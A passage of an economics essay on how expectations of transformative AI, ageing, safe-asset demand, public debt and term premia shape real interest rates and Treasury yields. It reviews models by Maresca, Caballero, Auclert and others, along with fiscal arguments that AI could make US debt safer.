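| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from the step between λ = 0 and λ = 1, so wealth has to matter for the result to hold, but the richest don't have to take everything. Without the race, the one-year rate barely moves, because AI probably won't arrive next year and people's expectations of being rich in 2045 have little effect on interest rates until 2027. With the race, the one-year rate rises because households want capital immediately.

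All households save equally and end up with equal shares, so they give up consumption but gain no advantage over one another. At λ = 1 they start out saving about 80% of output. At λ = 0 they run down their capital for the first five to twelve years, because they expect to be rich later. Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme and expects that borrowing limits, differing beliefs and other real-world frictions would moderate it. This is a good reason not to take the 10% to 16% range literally either, because the same incentive produces both results.

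In both of Maresca's models, fear of automation makes people save more, but the effect on the safe rate depends on whether they can buy capital. If they can buy only bonds, their extra saving lowers the rate. If they can also buy capital, and capital gives them a claim on AI that bonds don't, they demand a high interest rate to hold bonds. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

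The 2025 result also requires that bonds not count as wealth when households divide up the AI labour. If they did, bonds and capital would bring the same advantage, and the interest rate would equal the ordinary return on capital, which falls as households accumulate more capital. Maresca leaves open whether the division happens through markets or politics. A political settlement that favoured the rich would presumably also favour people with large bond holdings. The assumption is more convincing if the division happens through markets, because the price of AI capital might jump before bondholders could sell their bonds and buy it.

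Even then, the race occurs only if the supply of AI labour is fixed. If firms could keep building AI workers as they now build data centres, a household that missed the start could buy in later. Maresca mentions this alternative but leaves it to future research.

The 2025 model also leaves out extinction. Including it would raise rates by making people more impatient, as in the Ramsey rule, but it would also make the race less worthwhile, since people who die can't benefit from a claim on AI labour. The race adds 7 to 13 percentage points to the one-year rate in the table at λ = 1, so if extinction replaced some of the futures in which the race pays off, the rate would probably fall but stay above its level without AI.

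### Owners who save more as they grow richer

Workers do no saving at all in the model that Caballero presents in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026). They spend their wages, and the owners of capital alone determine the interest rate. These owners gain from AI, so on the Ramsey logic they should save less. Caballero assumes that they also value wealth for its own sake. Their well-being at each moment is log c + θW, where c is their consumption, W is their wealth and θ is the strength of that motive. The interest rate they require is then

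r = ρ − θc + growth of c

Once the economy settles down, their consumption stops growing and they spend exactly the return on their wealth, so that c = rW. Substituting this gives

r = ρ/(1 + θW)

If ρ is 4% and wealth is high enough that θW equals 0.25, the interest rate is 3.2%. If AI then quadruples the owners' wealth, θW rises to 1 and the rate falls to 2%.

The return on capital normally falls as more of it accumulates, which limits how much wealth its owners can build up. In Caballero's model, AI relaxes that limit because an AI system is capital that does a worker's job, so investing in AI adds labor to work with the machines and buildings firms already have. The return on capital stays flat until data, electricity or firms' ability to absorb the technology runs short. As owners get richer, they accept a lower return. The economy can therefore settle with either little capital and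 a higher interest rate or a lot of capital and a lower one. Wages are higher in the second state, but workers' share of income is smaller.

Investors with accurate expectations would never take the economy from the first state to the second, because they would have to pay a high price for capital before there was enough of it to justify the price. Caballero argues that excessive optimism can move the economy between the two. Investors overestimate the return on AI, bid up its price and finance a building boom, during which the real interest rate rises. If the optimism lasts long enough, the capital stays in place after prices fall and the interest rate settles at its lower level. If investors lose faith too early, the economy returns to the first state.

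This result depends on the wealth motive. With θ = 0, the interest rate always returns to ρ, however rich the owners become, and in general the economy has only one resting point. The assumption has some support from work by the economist Ludwig Straub, which Caballero builds on, in which richer households spend less of each extra dollar. But Caballero does not estimate θ, and the numbers behind his charts are illustrative, so the model gives the direction of the change in the interest rate but not its size.

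Caballero's theory is also a poor guide to interest rates during growth of 30% a year. Faster growth still raises the interest rate in the first equation, and his low rate applies to a long-run state in which growth has stopped. A thirty-year bond bought today would cover part of the high-rate boom as well as the calmer period after it, so its yield could rise or fall. Caballero nevertheless regards the fall in yields around AI model releases as consistent with his theory, because he sees each release as news about the long-run state. Andrews and Farboodi list his mechanism and Maresca's among the possible explanations for that fall, along with a fiscal one in which faster growth makes US government debt safer.

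Extinction risk would still raise the rate here, but by less than in the Ramsey rule. A yearly extinction risk of *h* adds to the owners' impatience, so the resting rate becomes (ρ + *h*)/(1 + θW). With θW = 1, a 1% yearly risk adds half a percentage point.

### Habits and new goods

Rates could also stay low if everyone shared equally in the gains. That would require an extra dollar to remain valuable to people who had become much richer.

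One possibility is that people judge their own consumption against everyone else's, which economists call an external habit. In the simplest version, people care only about the dollar gap between the two. If everyone's consumption doubles, the gap stays at zero for people with average consumption, so the interest rate stays at ρ however fast the economy grows.

This depends heavily on measuring the gap in dollars. An extra $1,000 puts someone 2% ahead of neighbours who consume $50,000 but only 1% ahead of neighbours who consume $100,000. If people care about the percentage, the value of a dollar falls as it does under log utility, and the interest rate again rises one for one with growth. Percentages seem to describe such a large boom better, because after a hundredfold rise in incomes, few people would mind falling $1,000 behind as much as they do today. The argument is weaker still if habits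 adjust slowly. A jump to 30% growth would then leave people consuming far more than they were used to for several years, which would give anyone who expected it a reason to borrow beforehand.

The other possibility is the steady supply of new goods that Trammell and another economist, Paul Scanlon, have explored. Suppose people divide their spending evenly among N kinds of goods and get less out of each additional unit of any one kind. The value of an extra dollar then depends on spending per kind, C/N, and the Ramsey rule becomes

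r = ρ + (g − n)/σ

where *n* is the growth rate of N. If the number of goods grows as fast as spending, growth has no effect on the interest rate. Unlike Decker's argument about better quality, this works even with log utility, because people spread their money more thinly instead of getting more out of the same purchases.

To cancel the effect of 30% growth on the real rate, though, the number of equally attractive kinds of goods would also have to grow by 30% a year. If it grew by 10%, the real rate under log utility and ρ = 1% would still be 21%. In the survey regressions by Chow and colleagues, real rates rise by about half a point for each point of expected growth, which would fit log utility with variety growing half as fast as spending. If that ratio held in an AI boom, 30% growth would mean a real rate of about 16%.

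AI might invent new goods faster than it expands output. Medicine is probably the best example. People who expected to buy extra decades of healthy life in the 2040s would have good reason to save for them, however rich they expected to be, and that saving would push interest rates down. Extinction risk would still raise rates, even with external habits or new goods.

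## How ageing populations move interest rates

Long-term real interest rates in rich countries fell for decades before the pandemic, and some economists think ageing explains nearly all of the lasting decline. In *Understanding the New Normal*, Gagnon, Johannsen and Lopez-Salido (2016) modelled the US economy using data on population, families, life expectancy and employment. The equilibrium real rate in their model falls by 1¼ percentage points after 1980, which is essentially all of the permanent decline by some estimates. They also concluded that low rates were largely predictable. If they are right, real yields in the 2010s were low mainly because of much earlier births and deaths, and we can learn little from their low level about investors' views on AI.

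### From ages to interest rates

Populations age because people live longer and have fewer children. *Demographics and Real Interest Rates* (Carvalho, Ferrero and Nechio, 2016) distinguishes three ways ageing affects the real interest rate.

People who expect a longer retirement save more for it, which pushes interest rates down. Rachel told Eberly and colleagues that the average worker in 1970 expected about seven years of retirement, while a worker today or a few years from now will expect more than twenty.

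When people have fewer children, the workforce eventually grows more slowly. Firms need fewer new offices and machines, and each worker has more of the existing ones to use, so one more machine adds less to output. This lowers the return on capital, which in turn lowers the interest rate.

Some decades later, the number of retirees per worker also rises. Retirees run down their savings, which pushes interest rates up. In the model of the 1970 economy in _What Next for r*?_ (Rachel, 2025), retirees spend 14.7% of their wealth each year and workers spend 7.3%, so total spending rises when retirees hold more of the wealth.

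Population growth does not appear in the Ramsey rule, because the household in that rule lives for ever. It does appear once people are born without wealth, save and die. In the simplest model of this kind, people work for one period of thirty years and are then retired for a fraction *p* of the next. With log utility, workers save the share

s = βp/(1 + βp)

of their wages, where β is the discount factor over thirty years. Retirees spend everything they have. Suppose that wages are two-thirds of output *Y*, that capital earns the other third, and that machines and buildings wear out within thirty years. The next generation's capital is then whatever today's workers save:

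K′ = s × ⅔Y

That capital earns a third of the next generation's output, ⅓Y′, so each unit of it returns ⅓Y′/K′, or (Y′/Y)/(2s). Once the economy has settled down, output grows at the rate *n* + *g*, where *n* is population growth and *g* is productivity growth. The yearly real rate is therefore

r = n + g − ln(2s)/30

Productivity growth raises the rate one for one, as it does in the Ramsey rule with log utility, and population growth now does the same. Each generation of workers uses the capital that the previous one saved. If the new generation is smaller, each worker has more capital and the return on capital is lower.

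The table assumes productivity growth of 2% a year and a time preference of 1% a year, which makes β about 0.74.

| Retirement and population growth | Retirees per worker | Share of wages saved | Net saving, % of output | Capital, in years of output | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, 1% a year | 0.25 | 20% | 8% | 1.6 | 6.1% |
| 20 years, 1% a year | 0.49 | 33% | 13% | 2.7 | 4.4% |
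| 20 years, no growth | 0.67 | 33% | 10% | 3.6 | 3.4% |

Doubling the length of retirement lowers the interest rate by 1.7 percentage points, and ending population growth lowers it by another 1.0. In the last row, retirees' spending reduces net saving from 13% to 10% of output, but the interest rate still falls because a workforce that has stopped growing needs less new capital. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. The model omits pensions, bequests and government debt, all of which would change the results.

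### How large the effect has been

Carvalho and his co-authors estimate that ageing lowered interest rates in developed economies by at least 1.5 percentage points between 1990 and 2014, according to the abstract in the American Economic Association's *Declining Natural Rate of Interest* (2018). Rachel studies the advanced economies as a bloc, from 1970 to a long-run state roughly reached by 2050. The later journal version of *Understanding the New Normal* (Gagnon, Johannsen and López-Salido, 2021) lowered its US estimate to a little more than one point since the 1980s. It added that the baby boom had pushed rates up between 1960 and the 1980s, so part of the later fall was a return to normal.

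These three groups built complete models of the economy. Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, rely more directly on data. They hold the wealth and earnings of Americans at each age fixed at their 2016 levels and change only the number of people at each age. Older people own more and earn less, so an older population wants to hold more wealth relative to national income. They then calculate how far returns must fall for the wealth people want to hold to match the assets that firms and governments supply.

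They also compared their result with three earlier studies, which the table includes.

| Study | Place and period | Effect of demographics on the real rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Peruffo and Platzer (2024) | United States, 1965–2015 | −0.7 |
| Gagnon and colleagues | United States, since 1980 | −1.25, later just over −1 |
| Carvalho and colleagues | Developed economies, 1990–2014 | −1.5 or more |
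| Auclert and colleagues (2025) | United States, 1950–2024 | −1.6 |
| Rachel and Summers (2019) | Advanced economies, 1971–2019 | −1.9 |
| Rachel | Advanced economies, 1970–2050 | −2.75 |
| Eggertsson, Mehrotra and Robbins (2019) | United States, 1970–2015 | −3.7 |

Every study finds that demographics lowered the rate, but the largest estimate is five times the smallest. Differences in period and country explain some of the gap, but Peruffo and Platzer studied the same country as Eggertsson and his co-authors, over nearly the same years, and the two estimates still differ. Auclert and colleagues give one reason to discount the largest estimate. In the model behind it, changes in the age mix raise the demand for wealth by much more than they do in the data. The model's interest rate also has to move further to absorb a given rise in demand.

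A more basic disagreement is over how much more people save when they expect to live longer. Rachel and Carvalho both use a model in which every worker has the same chance of retiring each year and every retiree the same chance of dying, whatever their age. This simplifies the mathematics, but it produces retirees in their twenties and workers aged 200. In a published comment on Rachel's paper, Adrien Auclert simulated the model with the life expectancy of 2050 and found people over 120 holding enormous fortunes. He suspects that the model greatly overstates how much extra saving longer lives cause. Many old people keep their wealth to leave to their children or to pay for care at the end of life. They would hold much of it even if they expected to die at the usual age, so a longer life gives them less reason to save more.

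This objection seems right, and it makes the 2.75 points look too high. Auclert read that figure off one of Rachel's charts. In the same chart, r* falls by 5.3 points in total, of which 2 come from interactions between ageing, slower growth and the other forces. So even within a single model, the decline can't be cleanly divided between ageing and the other forces.

The studies also measure different rates. Auclert and colleagues estimate the average return on all wealth, about a tenth of which is government bonds, and assume that the gap between risky and safe returns does not depend on age. *Aging interest rates inflation and output* (2025) suggests that the gap might depend on age. In its model, fitted to Japanese households, ageing raises demand for liquid assets, including government debt, more than demand for homes and durable goods. If investors elsewhere behave the same way, ageing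 could lower government bond yields more than it lowers the average return on wealth.

It is also unclear which countries' populations matter. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* of Rachel's 2025 paper, a French participant pointed out that savers in a small ageing country would invest abroad. Marco Del Negro, who also commented on the paper, estimated long-run trends in real rates for eighteen advanced economies and found that the trends became almost identical after about 1990. The yield on a US Treasury bond therefore probably depends on ageing in Germany, Japan and China as well as in the United States, so a model of the US population alone may miss part of the effect.

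### Whether retirees will push rates back up

Most economists agree that ageing has lowered real interest rates so far, but they disagree about how rates will change once the large generations born after the Second World War have retired.

Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan argued in 2020 that the effect would reverse. Workers in late middle age save a lot, so rates fell while there were many of them. As they retire, they stop saving and start spending, while a shrinking group of workers has to produce what they consume. Saving becomes scarce and rates rise. Larry Summers similarly predicted "less saving because aging has happened" in April 2023.

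Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2024), in *Demographics, Wealth, and Global Imbalances in the Twenty-First Century*, accept the premise about saving. Using surveys and population projections for 25 countries, they find that ageing alone will reduce the national saving rate in 24 of them by 2100. They reject the conclusion about interest rates. For wealth to remain a constant multiple of output, it has to grow as fast as output does, so in the long run

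wealth/output = (saving/output)/growth

In an economy that grows by 3% a year and saves 15% of its output, wealth settles at five times output. If ageing cuts growth to 2% and saving to 12%, wealth rises to six times output even though people save less. Savers then compete to hold a limited supply of shares, buildings and bonds, and the return falls. The same thing happens in the last two rows of the two-period example.

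Their estimate follows from a short calculation. If returns did not change, ageing between 2016 and 2100 would raise the wealth that people want to hold, relative to output, by 31.7 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm), or about 37%. Each one-percentage-point fall in returns offsets 29.5 log points of that increase, because people want to hold less wealth and firms invest more. Dividing the first number by the second gives a fall of 1.07 percentage points. A fuller model with bequests, later retirement and changes in taxes gives 1.24. Across the values they consider plausible for how readily people shift spending over time and how readily firms replace workers with machines, the fall ranges from 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

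In a discussion of *Understanding the New Normal*, Sajedi (2017) stressed that the model by Gagnon and his co-authors showed no reversal of the earlier decline in rates, even though the baby boom that drove much of it was temporary. Carvalho, Ferrero and colleagues (2025), in *Demographics and Real Interest Rates Across Countries and Over Time*, also expect demographics to keep pushing real rates down. Ludwig Straub, a co-author of the 2025 paper, had earlier written a paper with Atif Mian and Amir Sufi (2021) that leaned towards a reversal. The 2021 paper used saving rates, whereas the 2025 paper uses stocks of wealth.

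The argument from stocks is convincing for the long run, because the equation above must hold whenever wealth and output grow together. It is less convincing for the next ten or twenty years, when the post-war generations could run down their wealth faster than growth slows. It also assumes that future retirees will spend their wealth as slowly as retirees did in 2016. If they have to spend much more on care, Goodhart and Pradhan could be partly right.

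Ageing could also raise interest rates through government borrowing rather than a shortage of private saving. In the 2025 paper, Auclert and colleagues project that US spending on public pensions and health care for the old and poor will rise from 11% of GDP to nearly 20% by 2100, because of ageing alone. If the government borrowed to pay for it, public debt would rise by more than 500% of GDP. Savers would eventually want a higher return to hold that much debt, and this would outweigh the fall in interest rates of about 1.2 percentage points that Auclert and colleagues expect from greater demand for wealth.

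### What this means for reading the level

In the earlier example, a 20% chance of transformative AI within thirty years would add about 0.74 points to the thirty-year real yield. The lowest and highest US estimates of the effect of demographics differ by 2.9 points, about four times as much. If an analyst used the larger estimate when the smaller one was correct, the analyst would expect a yield 2.9 points lower than ageing justified. Attributing the whole difference to AI would imply a nearly 60% chance of transformative AI within thirty years, even if investors thought it much less likely.

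The baseline remains uncertain even if we choose one model. Rachel gives a range of 0% to 1.2% for r* in 2025, and warns of considerable uncertainty even around that range. A baseline that could be wrong by 1.2 points is compatible with any chance of transformative AI from zero to 30%.

Ageing also changes how to interpret the low yields that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed to in 2023. If ageing had lowered the baseline yield, meaning the yield without any expectation of transformative AI, to 1%, then the actual thirty-year yield of 1.6% would have been consistent with investors giving transformative AI a chance of about 16%. That weakens the claim that investors expected little from AI over thirty years. It is much weaker evidence that they could have expected transformative AI very soon, because that expectation would raise the yield by more than even the largest estimate in the table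 of how much ageing lowers it.

A rise in yields despite ageing would not necessarily mean that investors expect growth anywhere near 30% a year. In one of Rachel's scenarios, AI raises productivity growth by 0.75 points for ten years and by 0.25 points after that, while large firms gain market power and machines take over some work. Together, these changes raise r* by about one point over several years, enough to offset more than a third of the effect he attributes to demographics.

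### Slow changes and sudden ones

Ageing is easier to rule out as the cause of a sudden change in yields than of a gradual one, because it is largely predictable. The people who will be over 65 in 2050 are already adults, and statisticians publish projections of how many will still be alive. In Rachel's model, people foresee changes in the lengths of working life and retirement, but changes in growth, markups and public debt surprise them.

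The yearly effects are also tiny. The fall that Auclert and colleagues project to 2100 averages about 1.5 basis points a year over 84 years, and even the estimate by Eggertsson and colleagues averages only 8 basis points a year. Investors who follow population projections will also have allowed for most of this already. Public debt, monetary policy or a change in the demand for safe assets might move a real yield by half a point within a few months, but expected ageing almost certainly would not.

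The United Nations has repeatedly overestimated fertility in its population projections. Its middle projection has the US rate settling at 1.65 children per woman, but the rate is already lower than that and still falling. Auclert and colleagues therefore average the middle and low projections. But children born this year won't join the workforce for about two decades, so even a large revision to fertility should affect distant forward rates more than near ones.

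Beliefs about how long people will live and work could change much faster, for example because of AI. Suppose investors became convinced that AI would transform medicine and lengthen retirement from 20 years to 25. In the two-period example without population growth, workers would raise their saving from 33% to 38% of wages. The thirty-year real rate would fall by about 0.3 points immediately, and by 0.5 points after the economy had fully adjusted. That would offset a good part of the 0.74-point rise from a 20% chance of transformative AI.

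The size of this effect depends on the same dispute about longevity. In Auclert and colleagues' fuller model, letting people account for their longer lives when deciding how much to save changes the projected fall in returns only from 1.41 to 1.43 points. A later retirement age matters more, reducing the fall from 1.43 to 1.25 points. If AI kept people healthy enough to work into their seventies, they would need to save less and rates would be higher. If it ended their careers at 55, they would need to save more, unless the government supported them. Investors could revise their expectations about longevity and retirement as soon as a laboratory announced a new AI system, long before population statistics changed.

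## Safe-asset demand, public debt and term premia

Ageing changes how much people want to save. The yield on a Treasury bond also depends on how much savers want that specific bond, how many such bonds the government sells, and how risky it seems to hold one for decades. The real rate in the Ramsey rule excludes these last three factors because it is the return on a loan that the borrower will certainly repay and that offers the lender only interest.

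### The demand for safety

In *The Safe Assets Shortage Conundrum*, Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas (2017) define a safe asset as simple debt that people expect to keep its value in a crisis. They argue that the world had too few safe assets. A few rich countries, above all the United States, issue most of them, while demand grows roughly with world output. Fast-growing countries that save a lot, such as China, therefore added more to demand than the issuing countries added to supply. Yields on safe bonds fell, while the return on business capital stayed roughly steady.

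Suppose capital earns 7% and safe bonds earn 3%. If more people want safety, bonds might yield 1% while capital still earns 7%, even though nobody has changed their mind about growth. Such a shift could hide a rise in yields due to AI, as ageing could, but it can happen within days, for example during a financial panic.

Treasuries also carry a convenience yield, which economists estimate by comparing them with close substitutes. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) reports a comparison with top-rated US corporate bonds, after subtracting the cost of insuring the corporate bonds against default. Before 2008, Treasuries typically yielded 30 to 60 basis points less. The gap widened to about 300 basis points in the financial crisis and 240 in March 2020, but since 2022 it has shrunk towards zero. Ten-year Treasuries yielded 22 basis points more on average than other rich countries' government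 bonds between 2017 and 2025, after converting the foreign bonds' payments into dollars at exchange rates fixed in advance.

Another method compares ordinary Treasuries with a combination of TIPS and inflation contracts that produces the same payments. Acharya and Laarits use this method and typically find a convenience yield of 10 to 40 basis points, according to NBER's summary of their research, *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*. The methods can give different results, because Treasuries can lose their advantage over German bonds and still be easier to sell than TIPS. None of them would detect a general shortage of safe assets, because such a shortage lowers the yields on both sides of the comparison.

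Growing public debt probably explains part of the decline, since investors will give up less to own another Treasury when Treasuries are plentiful. Lustig puts more weight on risk, because he thinks investors have stopped expecting Congress to raise taxes to cover new spending. Since 2022, Treasuries have tended to fall along with shares instead of protecting investors against those falls. Lustig concedes that energy shocks and tariffs could have caused this without changing how investors see government debt. But he argues that such shocks alone can't easily explain why long bonds stopped protecting investors in April 2025 while short ones still did.

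A fall in the convenience yield from 45 basis points to zero raises yields by 45 basis points, whatever caused the fall. An analyst who mistook this rise for a change in beliefs about AI would infer that investors assigned a 13% probability to transformative AI within thirty years, even if they thought there was no chance of it.

### What more public debt does to yields

When a government borrows more, it takes up savings that could have financed firms, which raises r*. Investors also have to hold more long-term bonds and may want a higher term premium in return. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) estimates that each additional percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises r* by 1.5 basis points and the ten-year term premium by 0.5, eventually raising the ten-year yield by almost 2.

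Such effects are hard to measure because recessions increase deficits and lower interest rates at the same time. In *The Causal Effect of Debt on Interest Rates*, Bhatt, Diercks and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by studying the two Georgia Senate elections of 5 January 2021. Investment banks expected the Democrats to pass about $900 billion of additional stimulus if they won both seats. Betting markets gave this roughly even odds, so the double victory raised expected borrowing by about $450 billion, or 2.1% of GDP. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 10 basis points within a day. After separating out inflation, Bhatt and colleagues find that each additional percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises the real ten-year yield by 3 to 4 basis points.

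This is a single event, and stimulus might also affect yields in other ways, but their estimates from changes in long-run debt projections are similar. NBER's *Revisiting the Relationship Between Interest Rates and Government Borrowing* summarises work by Plante, Richter and Zubairy, who find an effect of about 3 basis points using data from 1976 to 2025.

Bond prices respond to changes in the debt that investors expect. In testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, Gimbel (2026) calculated that policy since 2015 had raised federal debt projected ten years ahead by 49 percentage points of GDP. The last column of the table shows each estimate multiplied by 49.

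| Estimate | Effect on r*, basis points | Effect on term premium, basis points | Total per point of debt, basis points | Effect of 49 points, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.5 | 0.5 | almost 2 | about 1.0 |
| Bhatt and colleagues | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Plante, Richter and Zubairy | – | – | 3 | 1.5 |

Gimbel's own figure is 0.97 percentage points. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the 0.74 points that a 20% chance of transformative AI would add to a thirty-year real yield. According to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, CBO expects federal debt to rise from 99% of GDP in 2025 to 175% in 2056. If each percentage point of debt-to-GDP adds 2 to 3 basis points to yields, that increase would add 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points, though long yields presumably include some of this already because investors have seen the projections. Axios' *Big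 Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) reports that technology companies' bonds now compete with Treasuries for the same buyers.

The split of debt's effect between r* and the term premium matters for inferring beliefs about AI from yields. If Bhatt and colleagues are right, subtracting the term premium from a yield removes most of the effect of debt. If CBO is right, about three-quarters of the effect remains in r*, where it looks just like the effect of faster growth. In CBO's equation, r* also rises by 2.45 percentage points for each extra percentage point of growth in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The 49 points of debt therefore raise r* by the same amount as an extra 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth, which is about what a sizeable AI boom might add.

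### How models divide a yield

To separate r* from the term premium, economists need to know what short-term rates investors expect. A term-structure model estimates this from past data. It summarises the yields on bonds of different maturities with a few factors, estimates how those factors usually change, and projects the short-term rate forward. The average projected rate over a bond's life is the model's estimate of what investors expect. The rest of the bond's yield is the term premium, plus any other premiums the model allows for.

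The projection depends heavily on how quickly rates return to normal. Suppose the real short rate is 2 percentage points above its long-run average. If a fifth of the gap closes each year, the average rate expected five to ten years ahead is only 0.4 points above normal. If a twentieth closes each year, it is 1.4 points above. Two models fitted to the same yields could therefore produce estimates of r* that differ by a point, with term premium estimates that differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. Rates have moved so slowly over recent decades that the data don't show which speed is right.

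The four models that Christensen and Rudebusch compare also differ in the data they use and in whether they allow for the liquidity premium in TIPS yields. Two use both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS. This provides more data, but errors in modelling inflation can distort the estimate of r*, a serious concern after the unusual inflation of the pandemic years. The other two use only TIPS, which avoids modelling inflation. In each pair, one model allows for the liquidity premium and the other does not. Without that allowance, if TIPS become harder to sell, the resulting rise in their yields appears in the estimates as a higher r* or a higher term premium.

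The highest of the four estimates of r* is one percentage point above the lowest. If the lowest is taken as the baseline, that gap alone would correspond to a 26% chance of transformative AI within thirty years. The estimates differ much less on how r* has changed, with all four rising by about a point between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and 2025. Changes in r* are therefore more useful than its level, although the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all four models rely on TIPS.

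### Whether the term premium could reveal beliefs about AI

Instead of removing the term premium, one could look for beliefs about AI in it. Investors want extra return on a bond that loses value when they most need money, and accept less on a bond that gains value then. Using the stochastic discount factor *M* and the bond's return *R*, the premium is roughly

term premium ≈ −Cov(M, R)

when *M* averages about one.

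Suppose investors will learn next year whether AI is going to speed up growth, with even odds. Good news would raise real rates by one point and reduce the value of a ten-year bond by about 9%, while bad news would lower rates and raise the bond's value by about 9%. An extra dollar is worth 5% less than average to investors after good news and 5% more after bad news. Because the bond gains value when investors most need the money, they accept a lower return on it, and the premium is −0.05 × 9%, or about −0.45 percentage points a year. If the news had twice the effect on both the bond's price and the value of an extra dollar, the premium would be −1.8 points. More uncertainty about AI would then lower long yields, even if investors also expected faster growth.

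The premium changes sign if bonds fall after bad news about AI, for instance because slow growth would leave the government with more debt than it can manage. With the same numbers, the premium is then +0.45 points, and more uncertainty raises it. News of a higher extinction risk might have the same effect, since it would lower bond prices and probably share prices at the same time. In Maresca's model, where AI makes shareholders richer and workers poorer, a bond that gains value when AI advances protects workers but adds to shareholders' risk.

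A change in the term premium is therefore weak evidence about AI unless one already knows which of these mechanisms dominates. Yields also move for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2020, the ten-year yield rose by 68 basis points in eight trading days, which Lustig attributes to expected government borrowing and forced selling by hedge funds. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that, in the simplest version of their model, changes in uncertainty about consumption contribute very little to the fall in yields around AI releases.

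### Are Treasury investors betting on AI?

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose a different explanation for that fall. They argue that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and so make its debt more valuable.

Tax revenue grows with the economy, but much of government spending doesn't. Medicare and Medicaid costs depend mainly on the number of old people, and Congress sets many other budgets each year. A new retiree's Social Security pension depends on past wages, but after that it rises only with prices. According to the CBO rules of thumb that Kung and his co-authors use, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly over ten years, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would raise revenue by much more than it raised spending.

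These are small amounts for the US budget. In CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, the total deficit projected for 2027–2036 is $24.4 trillion. But the gains accumulate, and Kung and colleagues follow them for thirty years. They treat the market value of federal debt, $32.1 trillion, as the present value of all future primary surpluses, meaning revenue minus spending other than interest. Under CBO's projections, the next thirty years contribute *minus* $12.5 trillion, so investors must be counting on $44.6 trillion from the years after that. Extra growth increases the total:

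| Extra productivity growth per year | Gain if real interest rates don't change | Gain if real interest rates rise with growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $2.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 0.5 points | $13.3 trillion | $6.5 trillion |

With the extra 0.5 percentage points of annual growth, debt in 2055 would be about 124% of GDP instead of 172%. The $1.3 trillion gain is 4% of the value of the debt, and Kung and colleagues calculate that yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in, though they give 101 basis points for this scenario elsewhere in the same post. They find that the ten-year yield fell by an average of 6.6 basis points over the three days around each of 17 AI releases. Using the 70-basis-point estimate, each release would need to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 percentage points a year to explain this fall, which seems quite believable.

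The argument depends on what Congress does with the extra revenue. Kung and colleagues worry most about tax cuts, like those of 2001 and 2003 that followed the surpluses of the late 1990s. They stress that revenue grows faster than GDP because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets, but they say 7% faster in one place and 53% in another. Spending seems to matter more. Suppose revenue is 17, primary spending is 19, and GDP then rises by an extra 10%. If revenue grows only in line with GDP, to 18.7, the primary deficit shrinks from 2 to 0.3 if spending stays at 19, but widens to 2.2 if spending also grows by 10%.

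AI could also strain the budget through both spending and revenue. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, lists longer lives, support for displaced workers and an arms race among the possible costs. It adds that average tax rates might fall if more income went to capital instead of labour. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, include a higher capital share in their debt scenarios because the gain to the Treasury depends on who receives the extra income. Official projections already include some of the gain. CBO expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt AI, and KfW (2026), a German development bank, puts the effect at 0.1 percentage points of GDP growth a year, the same as in the smaller scenario.

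### Default insurance and the real interest rate

If AI made US debt safer, the price of credit default swaps, which insure investors against a government default, should fall. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear pattern in the price of five-year swaps around AI releases, although five-year Treasury yields fell.

This counts against the idea that investors became less worried about outright default. It is weaker evidence against Kung and colleagues, who expect most of the benefit to come through other channels. In their 101-basis-point estimate, 39 basis points come from lower expected inflation, 44 from a lower term premium and 17 from a higher convenience yield. These swaps don't compensate investors for inflation, so their price need not react when expected inflation falls. Lustig also reports that news of larger deficits has raised Treasury yields, especially since 2020, without systematically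 moving swap prices. If swap prices don't reflect bad fiscal news, we can infer little from their failure to reflect good news.

TIPS are a better test because they already protect investors from inflation. If Kung and colleagues are right, TIPS yields should fall by less than ordinary yields, and by at most 61 basis points in the same example. Their argument also implies that r* should rise with growth while the term premium falls. But Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of r* also fall around AI releases. Either the models wrongly attribute a fall in the term premium to r*, or something besides public finances is affecting yields.

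Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth also raises the real interest rate. When Kung and colleagues let real rates rise about one for one with productivity growth, the gain in the smaller scenario falls from $2.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion. If this reduction is proportional to the rise in rates, the gain disappears once rates rise by about 2.1 points for each point of growth. At the slope of roughly 0.5 in Chow and colleagues' survey data, the gain would be about $1.9 trillion. With CBO's coefficient of 2.45, it would become a loss of about $0.4 trillion. But that coefficient refers to total factor productivity. Converted to output per hour, it would be nearer 1.6, which leaves a gain of around half a trillion dollars. So even for a modest AI boom, whether the effect is a gain or a loss depends on how much real rates rise with growth, which economists still dispute.

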